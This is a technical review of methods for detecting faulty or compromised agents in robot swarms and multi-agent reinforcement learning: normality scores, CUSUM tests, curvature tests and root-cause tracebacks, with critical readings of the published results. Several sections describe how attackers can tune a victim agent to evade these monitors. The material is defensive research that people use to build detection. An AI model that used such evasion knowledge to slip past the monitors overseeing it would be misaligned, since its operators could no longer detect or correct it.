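Mobile robots can often observe their teammates directly, and researchers have studied fault detection in robot swarms for well over a decade. Swarm robots usually follow simple, hand-written rules, and many do the same job, so a faulty robot is easier to find than in a team with learned policies.

*Bugs with Features* (2025) explains how a single stopped robot can hold up a whole swarm when robots match their neighbours' movements. The healthy robots nearest to the stopped one slow down and stay close to it, their own neighbours do the same, and the swarm stops advancing. In the paper's approach, each robot uses its cameras to estimate its neighbours' speeds. It can mark a neighbour that moves too slowly as faulty and stop following it. This works even when the faulty robot's radio is dead, because the method needs no signal from that robot.

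Comparing robots only with each other could miss this kind of failure once it has spread. If robots normally move at 0.5 metres per second and one stops, it stands out at first. If its neighbours then slow to 0.05 metres per second, their speeds are close to its own, and the healthy robots look faulty too. A robot that also uses the expected speed for comparison can still detect that something is wrong, but it needs a record of which robot slowed down first to find the source.

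Robots can also compare the data they receive. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), each robot gets data from a main source and through several backup paths. It collects readings from each and computes a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a fault explains the differences between them than ordinary noise does. In a simplified version with normally distributed noise, the logarithm of this ratio is nd²/2σ², where n is the number of readings, d is the average difference between the sources and σ is the standard deviation of a single difference. With ten readings and σ = 0.1 metres, the logarithm is 1.25 for an average difference of 0.05 metres and 20 for an average difference of 0.2 metres.

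The paper sets the alarm threshold from the median and the spread of the middle half of these values, so one extreme value cannot move it much. The robot then counts how many backup paths exceed the threshold before it confirms a fault. Using several paths makes the robot less likely to flag a good source as faulty because one backup is bad.

*Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) lists other methods. Millard compared a robot's behaviour with a simulation of what it should be doing, Khadidos and others compared several neighbours' observations of the same robot, and Tarapore and others used a model of the immune system. The paper's research group has also diagnosed new faults by their similarity to faults the swarm had already resolved, which gives an operator a likely cause and a repair that worked before.

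Some of this work was done outside simulation. The group tested its diagnosis method on hardware, and *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2024) cites a 2019 study that detected faults in a swarm of physical robots by looking for unusual behaviour.

These comparisons get harder when agents have learned different roles. A warehouse robot that waits at a crossing may be broken, or it may be letting another robot pass. The comparisons also miss a flaw in a policy that all the robots share, because no robot will stand out. A monitor needs to compare each robot's behaviour with what that robot should do in its present situation, and the average behaviour of its teammates is a poor guide to that.

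## Detecting a misbehaving agent by predicting its actions

A learned model of each teammate can predict the actions expected of it. After enough normal runs, traffic signal A can predict what signal B will probably do next. If B's actions keep differing from the predictions, something may be wrong with B. Researchers have developed this method mainly to find compromised agents, but it can also flag broken ones.

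### A classifier backed up by predictions

*LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lischke, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) combines two kinds of long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information from one step to the next. The first classifies each step as normal or attacked, using the recent observations and actions of all agents, and a person checks the steps it flags. For the remaining steps, a separate network for each agent estimates how likely each action was. A step passes only if every agent's actual action had more than a minimum probability. The minimum is 0.10 in games with five actions, where a uniform guess would give each action 0.20, and 0.05 in StarCraft II, which has nine actions.

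The researchers attacked one agent for different shares of the run. Recall is the share of attacked steps that the detector caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were right. These are the results for attacks in the white-box setting, where the attacker has access to the networks:

| Share of run under attack | Simple Spread: precision | Simple Spread: recall | StarCraft II: precision | StarCraft II: recall |
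|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37% | 83% | 39% | 91% |
| 50% | 88% | 92.5% | 96% | 99% |
| 75% | 88% | 94% | 92% | 99% |
| 100% | 91% | 96% | 90% | 98.5% |

More than 60 per cent of the alarms were false, even though a quarter of the run was under attack. Lischke and colleagues attribute this low precision to training data in which half the steps were attacked. Precision would be much lower still on a real road, where attacks are far rarer.

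The classifier also needs labelled examples of attacks. The tests used the same kind of attack as the training data, so they do not show whether the classifier would recognise another kind. Both stages need every agent's data in one place.

### The normality score

The 2023 detector by Kazari, Shereen and Dán needs neither attack examples nor central data. Teammates do the checking, because an attacker who controls an agent could also corrupt its self-check. The method has three steps:

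1. Train the team and freeze the policies.
2. Run the team normally and train a recurrent network for each pair of agents i and j. From agent i's own observations and actions, the network predicts the probability of each action that j might take. Kazari and colleagues used 20,000 runs for this.
3. In operation, score each action that j takes by log(p(action taken) / p(most likely action)), average the scores over a window of recent steps, and raise an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

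The normality score is the average of the step scores. Suppose signal A's network assigns a probability of 0.80 to signal B picking its first phase and 0.05 to B picking its third. If B picks the first phase, the score for that step is log(0.80/0.80) = 0. If B picks the third, the score is log(0.05/0.80) = −2.77.

Dividing by the most likely action's probability corrects for uncertain predictions. If the network gives each of the four phases a probability of 0.25, every choice scores 0. Without the division, every choice would score log 0.25 = −1.39, and B would look suspicious only because A could not predict its action.

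*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already used the term "normality score" for a single agent, basing the score on a reward function learned from the agent's past behaviour.

### Choosing a score and a threshold

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, a paper first published in 2015, set out why testing predictions of this kind is hard. One agent observes another for five steps and has a prediction for each. The first three columns below come from their example, and the last two apply Kazari and colleagues' score to it:

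| Step | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Score | Expected score if the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | −1.79 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | −0.92 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | −1.25 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| Average | | | −0.93 | −0.29 |

The normality score compares each action with the prediction for that step. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes earlier methods that compared predicted probabilities with average frequencies over a window of past actions. Counting how often the agent chose each action would not be enough here, because the predictions change at every step.

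The other difficulty is setting the threshold. An average of −0.93 is well below the expected −0.29, but an operator needs to know how often an intact agent would score that low. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy answer such questions by simulating many sequences of actions from the predictions and estimating how unusual the real sequence is among them. In this example, an agent that followed the predictions would average −0.93 or lower only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so five steps are already fairly strong evidence.

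Kazari and colleagues' 2023 detector uses a fixed threshold instead. This is simpler but less exact. The expected score varies with the situation, from −0.14 to −0.45 in the table, so the same threshold is stricter in some situations than in others.

The length of the averaging window also affects how quickly misbehaviour is detected. Suppose the threshold is −0.5, and B behaves perfectly for 40 steps before it starts to score −2.77 at every step. An average over the whole run takes nine more steps to cross the threshold, while an average over the last ten steps takes two. But one or two odd choices by an uncompromised agent can pull a short-window average down, so a short window needs a lower threshold to avoid false alarms. In the StarCraft scenario where Kazari and colleagues compared window sizes at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, short windows detected attacks later because of this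 lower threshold.

### Results in StarCraft, Tag and foraging

The researchers tested the detector in two StarCraft scenarios, with teams of five and ten units; in Tag, where three agents hunt a prey; and in Level-Based Foraging with five agents. An attack counted as detected once any teammate raised an alarm. They manipulated either the victim's actions directly or its observations:

| AUC | StarCraft, 5 units | StarCraft, 10 units | Tag | Level-Based Foraging |
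|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated actions | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Manipulated observations | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

StarCraft was probably an easy test because a unit has more than ten possible actions, the predictors give some of them almost no probability, and an attacker who wants the team to lose is likely to choose one of those. Tag has only five actions, and they are almost equally likely at the start of a run, so early actions are little evidence of whether an agent is compromised.

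Detection delays follow the same pattern. In the ten-unit scenario, where battles last up to 150 steps, the detector needed fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. When the attack began at a random point in the first half of the battle, it needed about 20 steps or fewer. In Tag, detection took a larger share of the 25-step run.

### From separate actions to continuous controls

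A solar inverter sets its real and reactive power to any value within a range, rather than choosing from a short list. An operator could divide each range into intervals to use the 2023 detector, but the predictor would need an output for every combination of intervals, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of controls. With three intervals per control, five controls have 3⁵ = 243 combinations and nine have 19,683.

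The 2025 detector by Kazari and colleagues predicts a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which extends the bell curve to several quantities at once. For d controls, the network outputs d means and the d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries that determine the covariance matrix, or 20 outputs in total for five controls and 54 for nine.

Predicting the covariance requires extra outputs but improves detection, because an agent's controls often move together. Suppose two controls each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the action (1, 1) from the mean is about 1.1, and that of (1, −1) is 20. A predictor that treats the controls as independent gives both actions a distance of 2, so the second doesn't stand out as very unusual. When the researchers made this simplification, the AUC against random actions fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in one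 game and from 0.84 to 0.53 in another.

### Why the expected score is −d/2

The 2025 score is the logarithm of the predicted density at the action taken, divided by the highest density. A Gaussian is highest at its mean μ, and everything cancels except

z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where a is the action and Σ the predicted covariance. The score is therefore minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance.

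If the prediction is right, its average follows in three steps:

1. Rescale the deviation a − μ by the covariance. This gives d independent numbers y₁, …, y_d, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. The squared distance is then y₁² + … + y_d². Each term averages 1, so the sum averages d.
3. Multiplying by −½ gives a mean score of −d/2.

Each squared term also has a variance of 2, so the sum has a variance of 2d, and multiplying by (−½)² = ¼ gives d/2. Neither the expected score nor its variance depends on μ or Σ, so an inverter with two controls has an expected score of −1 at both midday and midnight, however uncertain the prediction is. This removes the weakness of the 2023 score, whose expected value changes with the situation.

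### The cumulative-sum test

A constant mean lets the detector use the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small deviations until their total is too large to be chance. The textbook version compares how likely each observation is under normal conditions and under attack. Dán (2025), in the lecture slides *From Pixels to Policies*, notes that this is difficult for learned teams because the distribution under attack depends on the attack, and both distributions depend on the state. With the Gaussian score, the detector only has to test whether the mean has moved away from −d/2.

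At each step it first standardises the score, s = (z + d/2) / √(d/2), and then updates two sums:

- low sum = max(0, previous low sum − s − k)
- high sum = max(0, previous high sum + s − k)

The allowance k makes both sums drift back to zero when the agent behaves normally. An alarm goes off when either sum exceeds its threshold. Here is an invented run for an inverter with two controls, so s = z + 1. It uses k = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, and the agent starts misbehaving at step 4.

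| Step | Squared distance | z | s | Low sum | High sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.0 | −3.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 (alarm) | 0 |

None of the last three actions is remarkable by itself. An intact inverter would deviate from the prediction by at least as much about 5, 3 and 8 per cent of the time, respectively. Three such deviations in a row would happen by chance only about once in 8,000 tries.

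Conversely, the high sum detects an agent whose actions match the prediction too well. An inverter that always does exactly what its teammates predict has s = 1 at every step, and its high sum passes 4 at the ninth step. An intact inverter would vary more, because it also responds to readings its teammates do not have.

Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025) study a related problem in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*. They prove that a generalised version of CUSUM is asymptotically optimal against one class of attacks, and they test it on a traffic routing game based on the Sioux Falls road network.

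### Does a bell curve fit?

To check the Gaussian assumption, Kazari and colleagues compared the average score in normal runs with −d/2. The two were close in all four test games, for example −2.010 against −2 and −4.441 against −4.5.

This check is weaker than it looks, because training chooses the covariance that makes the observed actions most likely, which pushes the average squared distance towards d whatever the true distribution is. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1) equally often, and its teammate cannot tell which it will choose. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1, so both normal actions score −0.5, which is the expected −d/2. Driving straight at the obstacle scores 0, the most normal score possible. The sum of the scores would be high enough to raise an alarm only if the robot kept driving at the obstacle, and by then it would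 have crashed.

The researchers acknowledge that predictions with several peaks could cause the method to fail. They suggest that a central detector might work better in such cases, because a teammate's observations contain too little information about what the agent observes.

### Results with continuous controls

The four games were Multiwalker, where five two-legged robots carry a package; Tag; World Comm, where a team of four chases an opponent; and Pistonball, where ten pistons push a ball. The strongest attack was a policy trained to minimise the team's reward. The researchers also tried random actions and small changes to the victim's normal actions. The table gives the AUC and, in brackets, the loss of reward as a share of the loss from the strongest attack:

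| Game | Strongest attack | Random actions | Small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 0.996 | 0.995 (66%) | 0.674 (32%) |
| Tag | 0.993 | 0.843 (91%) | 0.653 (31%) |
| World Comm | 0.995 | 0.677 (66%) | 0.884 (27%) |
| Pistonball | 0.999 | 0.997 (18%) | 0.581 (9%) |

The detector is very good against the strongest attack. The 2023 method, with the controls divided into intervals, had AUCs of 0.758 to 0.972 against that attack. It did better than the detector in 4 of the 20 combinations of game and attack, all of them weaker attacks in Tag or World Comm.

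The paper also concludes that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, but its figures do not fully support this. Random actions in World Comm reduced the team's reward by 19 per cent, yet the detector was not much better than chance at recognising them. This matters for ordinary faults, because a broken controller may behave more like the random attack than like a policy trained to do harm.

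The detector took fewer than five steps on average to find the most damaging attacks, at a very low false-alarm rate. This 2025 average is not comparable with the 2023 delays because it leaves out missed attacks, while the 2023 average counted their delay up to the end of the run.

Part of the improvement comes from CUSUM. Replacing it with a sliding average lowered the AUC against random actions in Multiwalker from 0.995 to 0.68, although the sliding average was better in 4 of the 20 combinations. CUSUM's performance also depends on its allowance. In the same test, the AUC was 0.85 with an allowance of 0, 0.99 with 0.5 and 0.55 with 1. An operator has to choose the allowance without knowing what the next attack or fault will look like.

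Two compromised agents were no harder to find than one. An attack counted as detected only if the detector found both agents, and by that measure the AUC was between 0.983 and 0.998 in Multiwalker and Pistonball. This is expected, because each agent's score depends on its own actions and the predictors had learned only from normal runs.

The researchers also tested a single-agent alternative, in which intact agents look for anomalies in their own observations. Its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.61 in the two games tested. At least with this method, one agent's abnormal actions were barely detectable in its teammates' observations, so it is better to score the actions directly.

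### An attacker who knows the detector

An attacker who knows how the detector works can make the victim behave more normally, but this usually reduces the damage. This trade-off appeared in the 2023 experiments on StarCraft and Tag. In Level-Based Foraging, however, one attack did as much damage as the strongest one, and the detector caught it only about 20 per cent of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for the agents to predict each other's actions, or that the task may need such precise cooperation that a small deviation ruins it. Either explanation could apply to real traffic signals, because agents at junctions on different roads observe little in common and a green wave depends on precise timing.

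In the 2025 experiments, the more cautious of two detector-aware attacks did between 61 and 88 per cent of the worst-case damage, and the AUC against it was 0.876 to 0.968. In World Comm, plain random actions did nearly as much damage as this attack and were much harder to detect, so the search for evasive attacks was incomplete and these figures are not a true worst case.

### Costs and conditions

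The number of predictors grows roughly with the square of the team's size, from 90 for ten agents to 9,900 for a hundred. Parameter sharing reduces this to one per watched agent, used by all its teammates. Sharing requires observations of the same size and some symmetry between the agents. In the 2025 tests it made little difference to accuracy, with AUCs of at least 0.994 against the strongest attack. But even with sharing, ten agents still produce 90 scores to monitor. Each score has two running sums, and any of the 180 sums can raise a false alarm.

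Other work deals with this by limiting alarms for the whole system. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) runs a CUSUM test for each of several harmful patterns, such as an overloaded shared resource, and divides a total alert budget of 0.05 among them. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* uses a statistical procedure that limits the share of false discoveries when testing many agents. It looks for payoffs that would not occur if the agents were playing an equilibrium, so it requires the payoffs but not a predictor for every pair.

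Dán states the aim as minimizing the worst-case detection delay while keeping the average time between false alarms above a given minimum. An operator would want to know that average time, but the published results for both detectors report false alarms per run.

Each agent must also have at least one teammate that can observe its actions. Robots can often infer a teammate's action from its movement. A traffic signal cannot observe the lights at the next junction, so it would need a data link. If a central system already logs every action, as on Interstate 24, it could run all the predictors.

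The predictors learn what is normal from recorded runs. If an attacker or a faulty sensor was affecting an agent in those runs, the detector learns the resulting behaviour as normal. When an operator retrains one of ten agents, the nine predictors of its actions are out of date, and the other predictors may be too if its teammates now face different situations.

Unfamiliar but correct behaviour also sets off alarms. Suppose signal B holds a green light for a fire engine. If its teammates' training runs included no fire engines, B may score −2.77 at every step. Conversely, two inverters that keep overcorrecting the voltage together may score as normal, because each one's predictor learned to predict the other's overcorrections.

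### What an operator can do with an alarm

Dán's slides report how much a team under attack gained from detecting the compromised agent and responding. The team won none of its games with standard MAPPO policies and 36 per cent with detection and response, about the same as with the best other defence (35 per cent). It won 75 per cent with an "oracle", presumably a version that is told which agent is compromised, so perfect identification would apparently have about doubled the win rate that detection achieved.

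*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) presents a learner that improves the team's decisions despite compromised agents, without identifying them. This could keep a service running, but it would not show a maintenance crew what to repair.

An alarm from Kazari and colleagues' detectors contains evidence that a person can inspect. A log entry could read "Signal A's prediction for signal B: phase 1, probability 0.80. Actual: phase 3, predicted probability 0.05." With CUSUM, the operator can also estimate when the trouble began by finding the last step at which the sum was zero. In the inverter example, this was step 3, three steps before the alarm. However, the prediction comes from a neural network, and the detector doesn't show why phase 1 was so likely.

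The alarm does not show why B chose phase 3 or how the consequences spread. B may be under attack, or it may be reacting sensibly to a fault somewhere else, so the agent with the lowest score may not be the source of the problem. The 2023 paper does not report how often, during an attack, its detector flagged a teammate that was not being attacked. Replaying B's logged observations through its policy would show whether something changed the action after the policy chose it. If nothing did, the next things to check are B's sensors and the traffic at the junction.

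## Finding the first agent to fail from the curvature of policies and critics

Shefin, Gupta and colleagues try to find the agent where a failure began, which they call "Patient-0", even when a different agent triggers the first alarm. Stage 1 of their method tests each agent's policy for instability and treats the first agent to cross its threshold as the candidate. Stage 2 uses critics to estimate how strongly the agents' actions affect each other, and traces that influence back from the candidate to a possible source. Both stages depend on curvature, which is how quickly a straight-line forecast becomes inaccurate as an input changes.

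### A test for manipulated images in Atari games

Stage 1 builds on a single-agent test from *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023). The test is meant to detect when an attacker has slightly changed a game image to make the policy pick a bad action. It changes the image a little further and measures how the policy reacts.

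It uses the cost J = −log p, where p is the probability of the greedy action, the one the policy rates highest. If p is 0.80, the cost is 0.22, and if p falls to 0.60, the cost rises to 0.51. For each observation s, the test works like this:

1. Compute the gradient ∇J, which gives the rate at which the cost changes with each input.
2. Choose a small change η = ε sign(∇J)/‖∇J‖, which pushes every input in the direction that raises the cost. The constant ε sets its size.
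3. Forecast the new cost with a straight line, J(s) + ∇J·η.
4. Compute the actual cost of the same action at s + η and subtract the forecast.

The Taylor remainder is the part of the change in loss that the linear forecast misses. Suppose the loss is 0.22 and the forecast is 0.30, but the probability of the greedy action drops to 0.60. The new loss is then 0.51, and the remainder is 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21.

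Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen record the mean and standard deviation of the remainder in a normal run. They flag an observation if its remainder is more than a set number of standard deviations above or below the mean. Each check takes one gradient and two evaluations of the policy, so it can run at every step.

In the theory behind the test, an attacker searches near one image for a point where the cost of some bad action is low, with a penalty for moving further away. Once the search settles at a local minimum, the cost cannot curve steeply downward in any direction, or the attacker could have lowered it further. If the penalty is the squared distance, its curvature is 2, so the curvature of the cost at that point is at least −2. Training has no such effect on normal images, because it adjusts the network's weights across many images, not the images themselves. Manipulated images should therefore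 have higher remainders than normal ones, and in the experiments they did.

The researchers tried six attack methods on seven games. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of normal images, the test caught between 68.7 and 100 per cent of manipulated ones. A simpler version, which applies a random change and measures only how much the cost changes, did worse in 40 of the 42 combinations of attack and game. When the attack was adapted to the test, losing at most a tenth of its impact, detection fell to between 38.1 and 84.9 per cent. Even without an attack, the test would raise about ten false alarms in every 1,000 steps.

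### The remainder is not quite a curvature

For a smooth function, the remainder is approximately ½ηᵀHη, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. But many policy networks are not smooth because they use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero. The network therefore consists of many linear pieces joined at kinks.

In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) derive the exact Hessian of this kind of loss for a ReLU network. It is W(diag(**p**) − **pp**ᵀ)Wᵀ, where **p** lists the probabilities of the actions and W contains the slopes of the current linear piece. This matrix has no direction of negative curvature.

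Yet Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen measured mostly negative remainders at normal images. If their networks used ReLU, as Atari agents usually do, the change η must have been large enough to cross a kink. The test would then measure the error of a linear approximation over a short distance, and its results would depend on the chosen ε.

The formula also implies that the curvature is close to zero when the policy gives one action a probability near 1. With two actions, it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A large remainder may therefore partly reflect a policy that spreads its probability across actions, which entropy would measure with less computation. Shefin and colleagues do not test whether the remainder provides information that entropy does not.

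### Stage 1 gives every agent its own test

Shefin and colleagues compute the remainder for each agent separately and compare it with that agent's remainders from normal runs. Suppose signal B's remainder normally averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, or 0.14. A remainder of 0.21 would flag B. If C crosses its own threshold two steps later, B is the candidate for the first agent to fail.

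The theory from the Atari work applies to observations that an attacker has optimised. It does not cover this use, because Shefin and colleagues disturb an agent by replacing its action. At the first disturbed step, the agent's observation and remainder are still normal. The remainder can change only once the forced action has altered what the agent observes.

Stage 1 may work in Simple Spread because the disturbed agent's view changes most. An agent forced off course sees every landmark and teammate shift relative to itself, while each teammate sees only that one agent out of place. Traffic signals are a harder case because if B releases cars too early, the largest change may appear in C's queue readings.

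### Stage 2 measures one agent's effect on another's critic

To estimate how agent B affects agent C, Stage 2 differentiates C's critic with respect to B's action. The gradient g gives the direction in which changing B's action would raise the critic's estimate fastest, and its size measures how sensitive the estimate is to B's action. The Hessian H describes how g changes. The method then computes the directional curvature, gᵀHg. Shefin and colleagues describe the influence as "accelerating" if the curvature is positive.

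An example with one control shows what the sign of gᵀHg means. Let the cost be a + a², where a is B's action, currently 0. Then g = 1, H = 2 and gᵀHg = 2. For a step of 0.5, a linear forecast gives a cost increase of 0.5, but the actual increase is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If the curvature is −1 instead, the cost is a − a²/2 and the same step raises it by only 0.375.

| Function | gᵀHg at a = 0 | Change for a step of +0.5 | Change for a step of −0.5 |
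|---|---|---|---|
| a + a² | 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| a (straight line) | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| a − a²/2 | −1 | +0.375 | −0.625 |

The last column shows that a step the other way lowers the cost, so positive curvature alone does not mean harm.

The sign is even harder to interpret for a critic, because a critic estimates reward. If the numbers in the table are rewards, the harmful step is −0.5. It loses 0.625 where the directional curvature is negative and only 0.25 where it is positive. Near the current action, "accelerating" influence therefore makes gains larger and losses smaller than the straight-line forecast. It would mean amplified harm if the function measured cost, but turning a reward into a cost reverses the sign of gᵀHg. Shefin and colleagues describe the derivatives as those of the critic, which suggests that they use rewards. A forced worst action is also usually far from the current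 action, so the curvature at the current action may not predict its effect well.

With several controls, the result depends on the direction of g. If g = (1, 2) and H is diagonal with entries 4 and −2, then gᵀHg = 1² × 4 + 2² × (−2) = −4. The result is negative despite the first control's positive curvature of 4, because the gradient is larger in the second control.

The program only needs the product Hg, so it does not have to build the whole matrix H. Singla and colleagues explain that computing Hg takes about as long as computing a gradient.

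### From alarms to a contagion graph

When Stage 1 flags an agent, Stage 2 looks at the five steps up to and including the alarm. For each teammate it calculates a critical rate, the share of those steps with positive directional curvature, and an influence score, the sum of the sensitivities over the same positive steps. This invented example is for signal B's influence on signal C, which Stage 1 flagged at step 7:

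| Step | Sensitivity | Directional curvature | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | Negative | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | Positive | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | Positive | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.7 | Positive | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.4 | Negative | 0 |

The critical rate is 3/5, and the influence score is 2.1. The traceback uses such scores to follow influence upstream from the first flagged agent, and the agent at the end of the chain is then identified as the first to fail. Shefin and colleagues suggest improving the method by allowing an agent several "parents" when influence is spread out, so the present version seems to follow a single path.

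The contagion graph shows the result, with each agent as a node. An arrow from agent B to agent C is labeled with the critical rate, the influence score and the number of steps the trouble took to spread. Each node is labeled with its instability occupancy, the share of the 15 steps after the agent's alarm in which its policy stayed unstable. An operator can see from the graph which agent the method identifies as the first to fail and how the trouble spread. The influence score has no natural unit, so a value of 2.1 is hard to interpret without typical values from the same team.

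Both windows would need adjusting for real equipment. If a traffic signal decides every five seconds, five steps last 25 seconds, and cars may take longer than that to reach the next junction. The window that ends with C's alarm would then not include the early release at B. The instability occupancy would not be complete until 75 seconds after the alarm, so it is more useful for an investigation than for a quick response.

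### Agent 1 raises the alarm, but agent 3 was disturbed

In the five-agent Simple Spread run mentioned earlier, with agents trained using MADDPG, the researchers disturbed agent 3, but agent 1 raised the first alarm, at step 7. The remainders of agents 0 and 2 also rose but stayed below their thresholds. An operator with only Stage 1 would inspect agent 1.

Stage 2 examines steps 3 to 7. Just before the alarm, agents 0, 2 and 3 all strongly influence agent 1. The method discards the steps without positive curvature, adds up the sensitivities, and traces the failure back to agent 3. Agent 1 was also the most persistently unstable agent after the alarm, so waiting for more Stage 1 data would probably not have corrected the mistake.

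The other case compares two attacks on agent 2 in a team of three. The researchers made one attack when agent 0's critic was highly sensitive to agent 2's action, with positive curvature, and the other when it was not. Agent 0's policy became more unstable, and for longer, after the first attack. The arrow from agent 2 to agent 0 also had a higher critical rate and influence score in that run. The arrow's higher values are weaker evidence than the policy's instability, because the researchers had chosen when to attack using the same two quantities.

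### The experiments

Shefin and colleagues tested the method on Simple Spread with three and five agents and on a StarCraft II battle of three units against three. They trained the agents with MADDPG and with heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO), which updates the agents' policies one after another and limits the size of each change.

The failures were worst-action attacks, which replace one agent's action with a harmful one. The researchers started from 500 base episodes for each Simple Spread team and 100 for StarCraft. For every ordered pair of agents, they ran each episode twice, disturbing the same agent with equal strength at a critical moment in one run and a robust moment in the other. A moment was critical if the other agent's critic was highly sensitive to the disturbed agent's action and the directional curvature was positive. It was robust if sensitivity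 was low and the curvature was zero or negative. A three-agent Simple Spread team has six ordered pairs, which gives 500 × 6 × 2 = 6,000 disturbed runs. A five-agent team has 20 pairs and 20,000 runs, and StarCraft has 1,200 runs.

The accuracy figures probably come from these disturbed runs, because 100 StarCraft episodes alone could not give a figure such as 94.8 per cent. Twelve runs share each StarCraft episode, so the runs are not independent tests.

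### How often the method named the right agent

In the next table, the correction rate is the share of downstream-first alarms for which the traceback found the true source. The last column is calculated from the two columns before the combined figure, assuming that the correction rate applies to every Stage 1 error and that the traceback never changes a correct answer.

| Team and algorithm | Stage 1 | Correction rate | Combined | Expected combined |
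|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents, MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents, HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

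Most of the accuracy comes from Stage 1. The traceback adds 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and adds least where Stage 1 was already almost always right.

Shefin and colleagues attribute the lower correction rate in the five-agent game to weak, scattered influence between the agents, and the higher rate in StarCraft to close cooperation in battle. Team size explains much of the difference. If an operator knows that the first alarm is wrong, a random guess among the remaining agents is right half the time in a team of three and a quarter of the time in a team of five. Three-agent teams have nearly the same correction rate in both games, about 67 per cent in Simple Spread and 68 to 71 per cent in StarCraft. Relative to guessing, the traceback did better in the five-agent team than in the three-agent teams.

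The researchers also argue that HATRPO's smoother training makes the remainders less noisy, while MADDPG's exploration noise makes them fluctuate. This is plausible, but two algorithms are too few to test it. HATRPO's policies may instead have been more confident, which would keep the remainder low in normal runs and make a disturbance easier to see.

### The missing seven points in StarCraft

In StarCraft with MADDPG, Stage 1 was wrong in 16 per cent of runs. Correcting 70.8 per cent of those errors would bring the accuracy to about 95 per cent, but the reported figure is 88.2 per cent. At least three things could explain the gap.

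Some errors may be runs in which no agent crossed its threshold, so the traceback had no alarm to start from. The correction rate covers only runs in which a downstream agent raised the first alarm. A gain of 4.2 points at a correction rate of 70.8 per cent implies that these made up about 5.9 per cent of all runs. The other errors, 10.1 per cent of runs, would then be missed failures, and a more sensitive threshold might catch some of them.

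The traceback may also have replaced right answers with wrong ones. If it corrected 70.8 per cent of all the errors, it would have gained 11.3 points, so it must have lost 7.1 points by overturning about one correct alarm in twelve. In that case, an operator would do better to inspect both the first flagged agent and the one the traceback identifies.

Alternatively, the figures may be inconsistent. The paper's text gives correction rates of 70.8 to 76.9 per cent for StarCraft, while its table gives 70.8 and 67.7. The text also mentions improvements of up to 8.2 points with MADDPG, but the largest in the table is 4.7. An 8.2-point gain to 88.2 per cent would have started from 80.0, so some numbers may come from an earlier version of the analysis.

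The paper lists "traceback accuracy" among its measures, which could help to separate these explanations, but the results table leaves it out.

### Do the influence scores predict instability?

The paired runs test whether an attack has a larger effect when Stage 2 predicts strong influence. The table shows how often the attack at the critical moment had the larger effect on the reward, the critic's value estimate, and how long the other agent stayed unstable. Random guessing would be right half the time.

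| Team and algorithm | Reward | Critic's value | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, MADDPG | 48.4% | 51.2% | 77.7% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, HATRPO | 62.3% | 59.6% | 74.0% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, MADDPG | 51.2% | 49.9% | 71.3% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, HATRPO | 56.6% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
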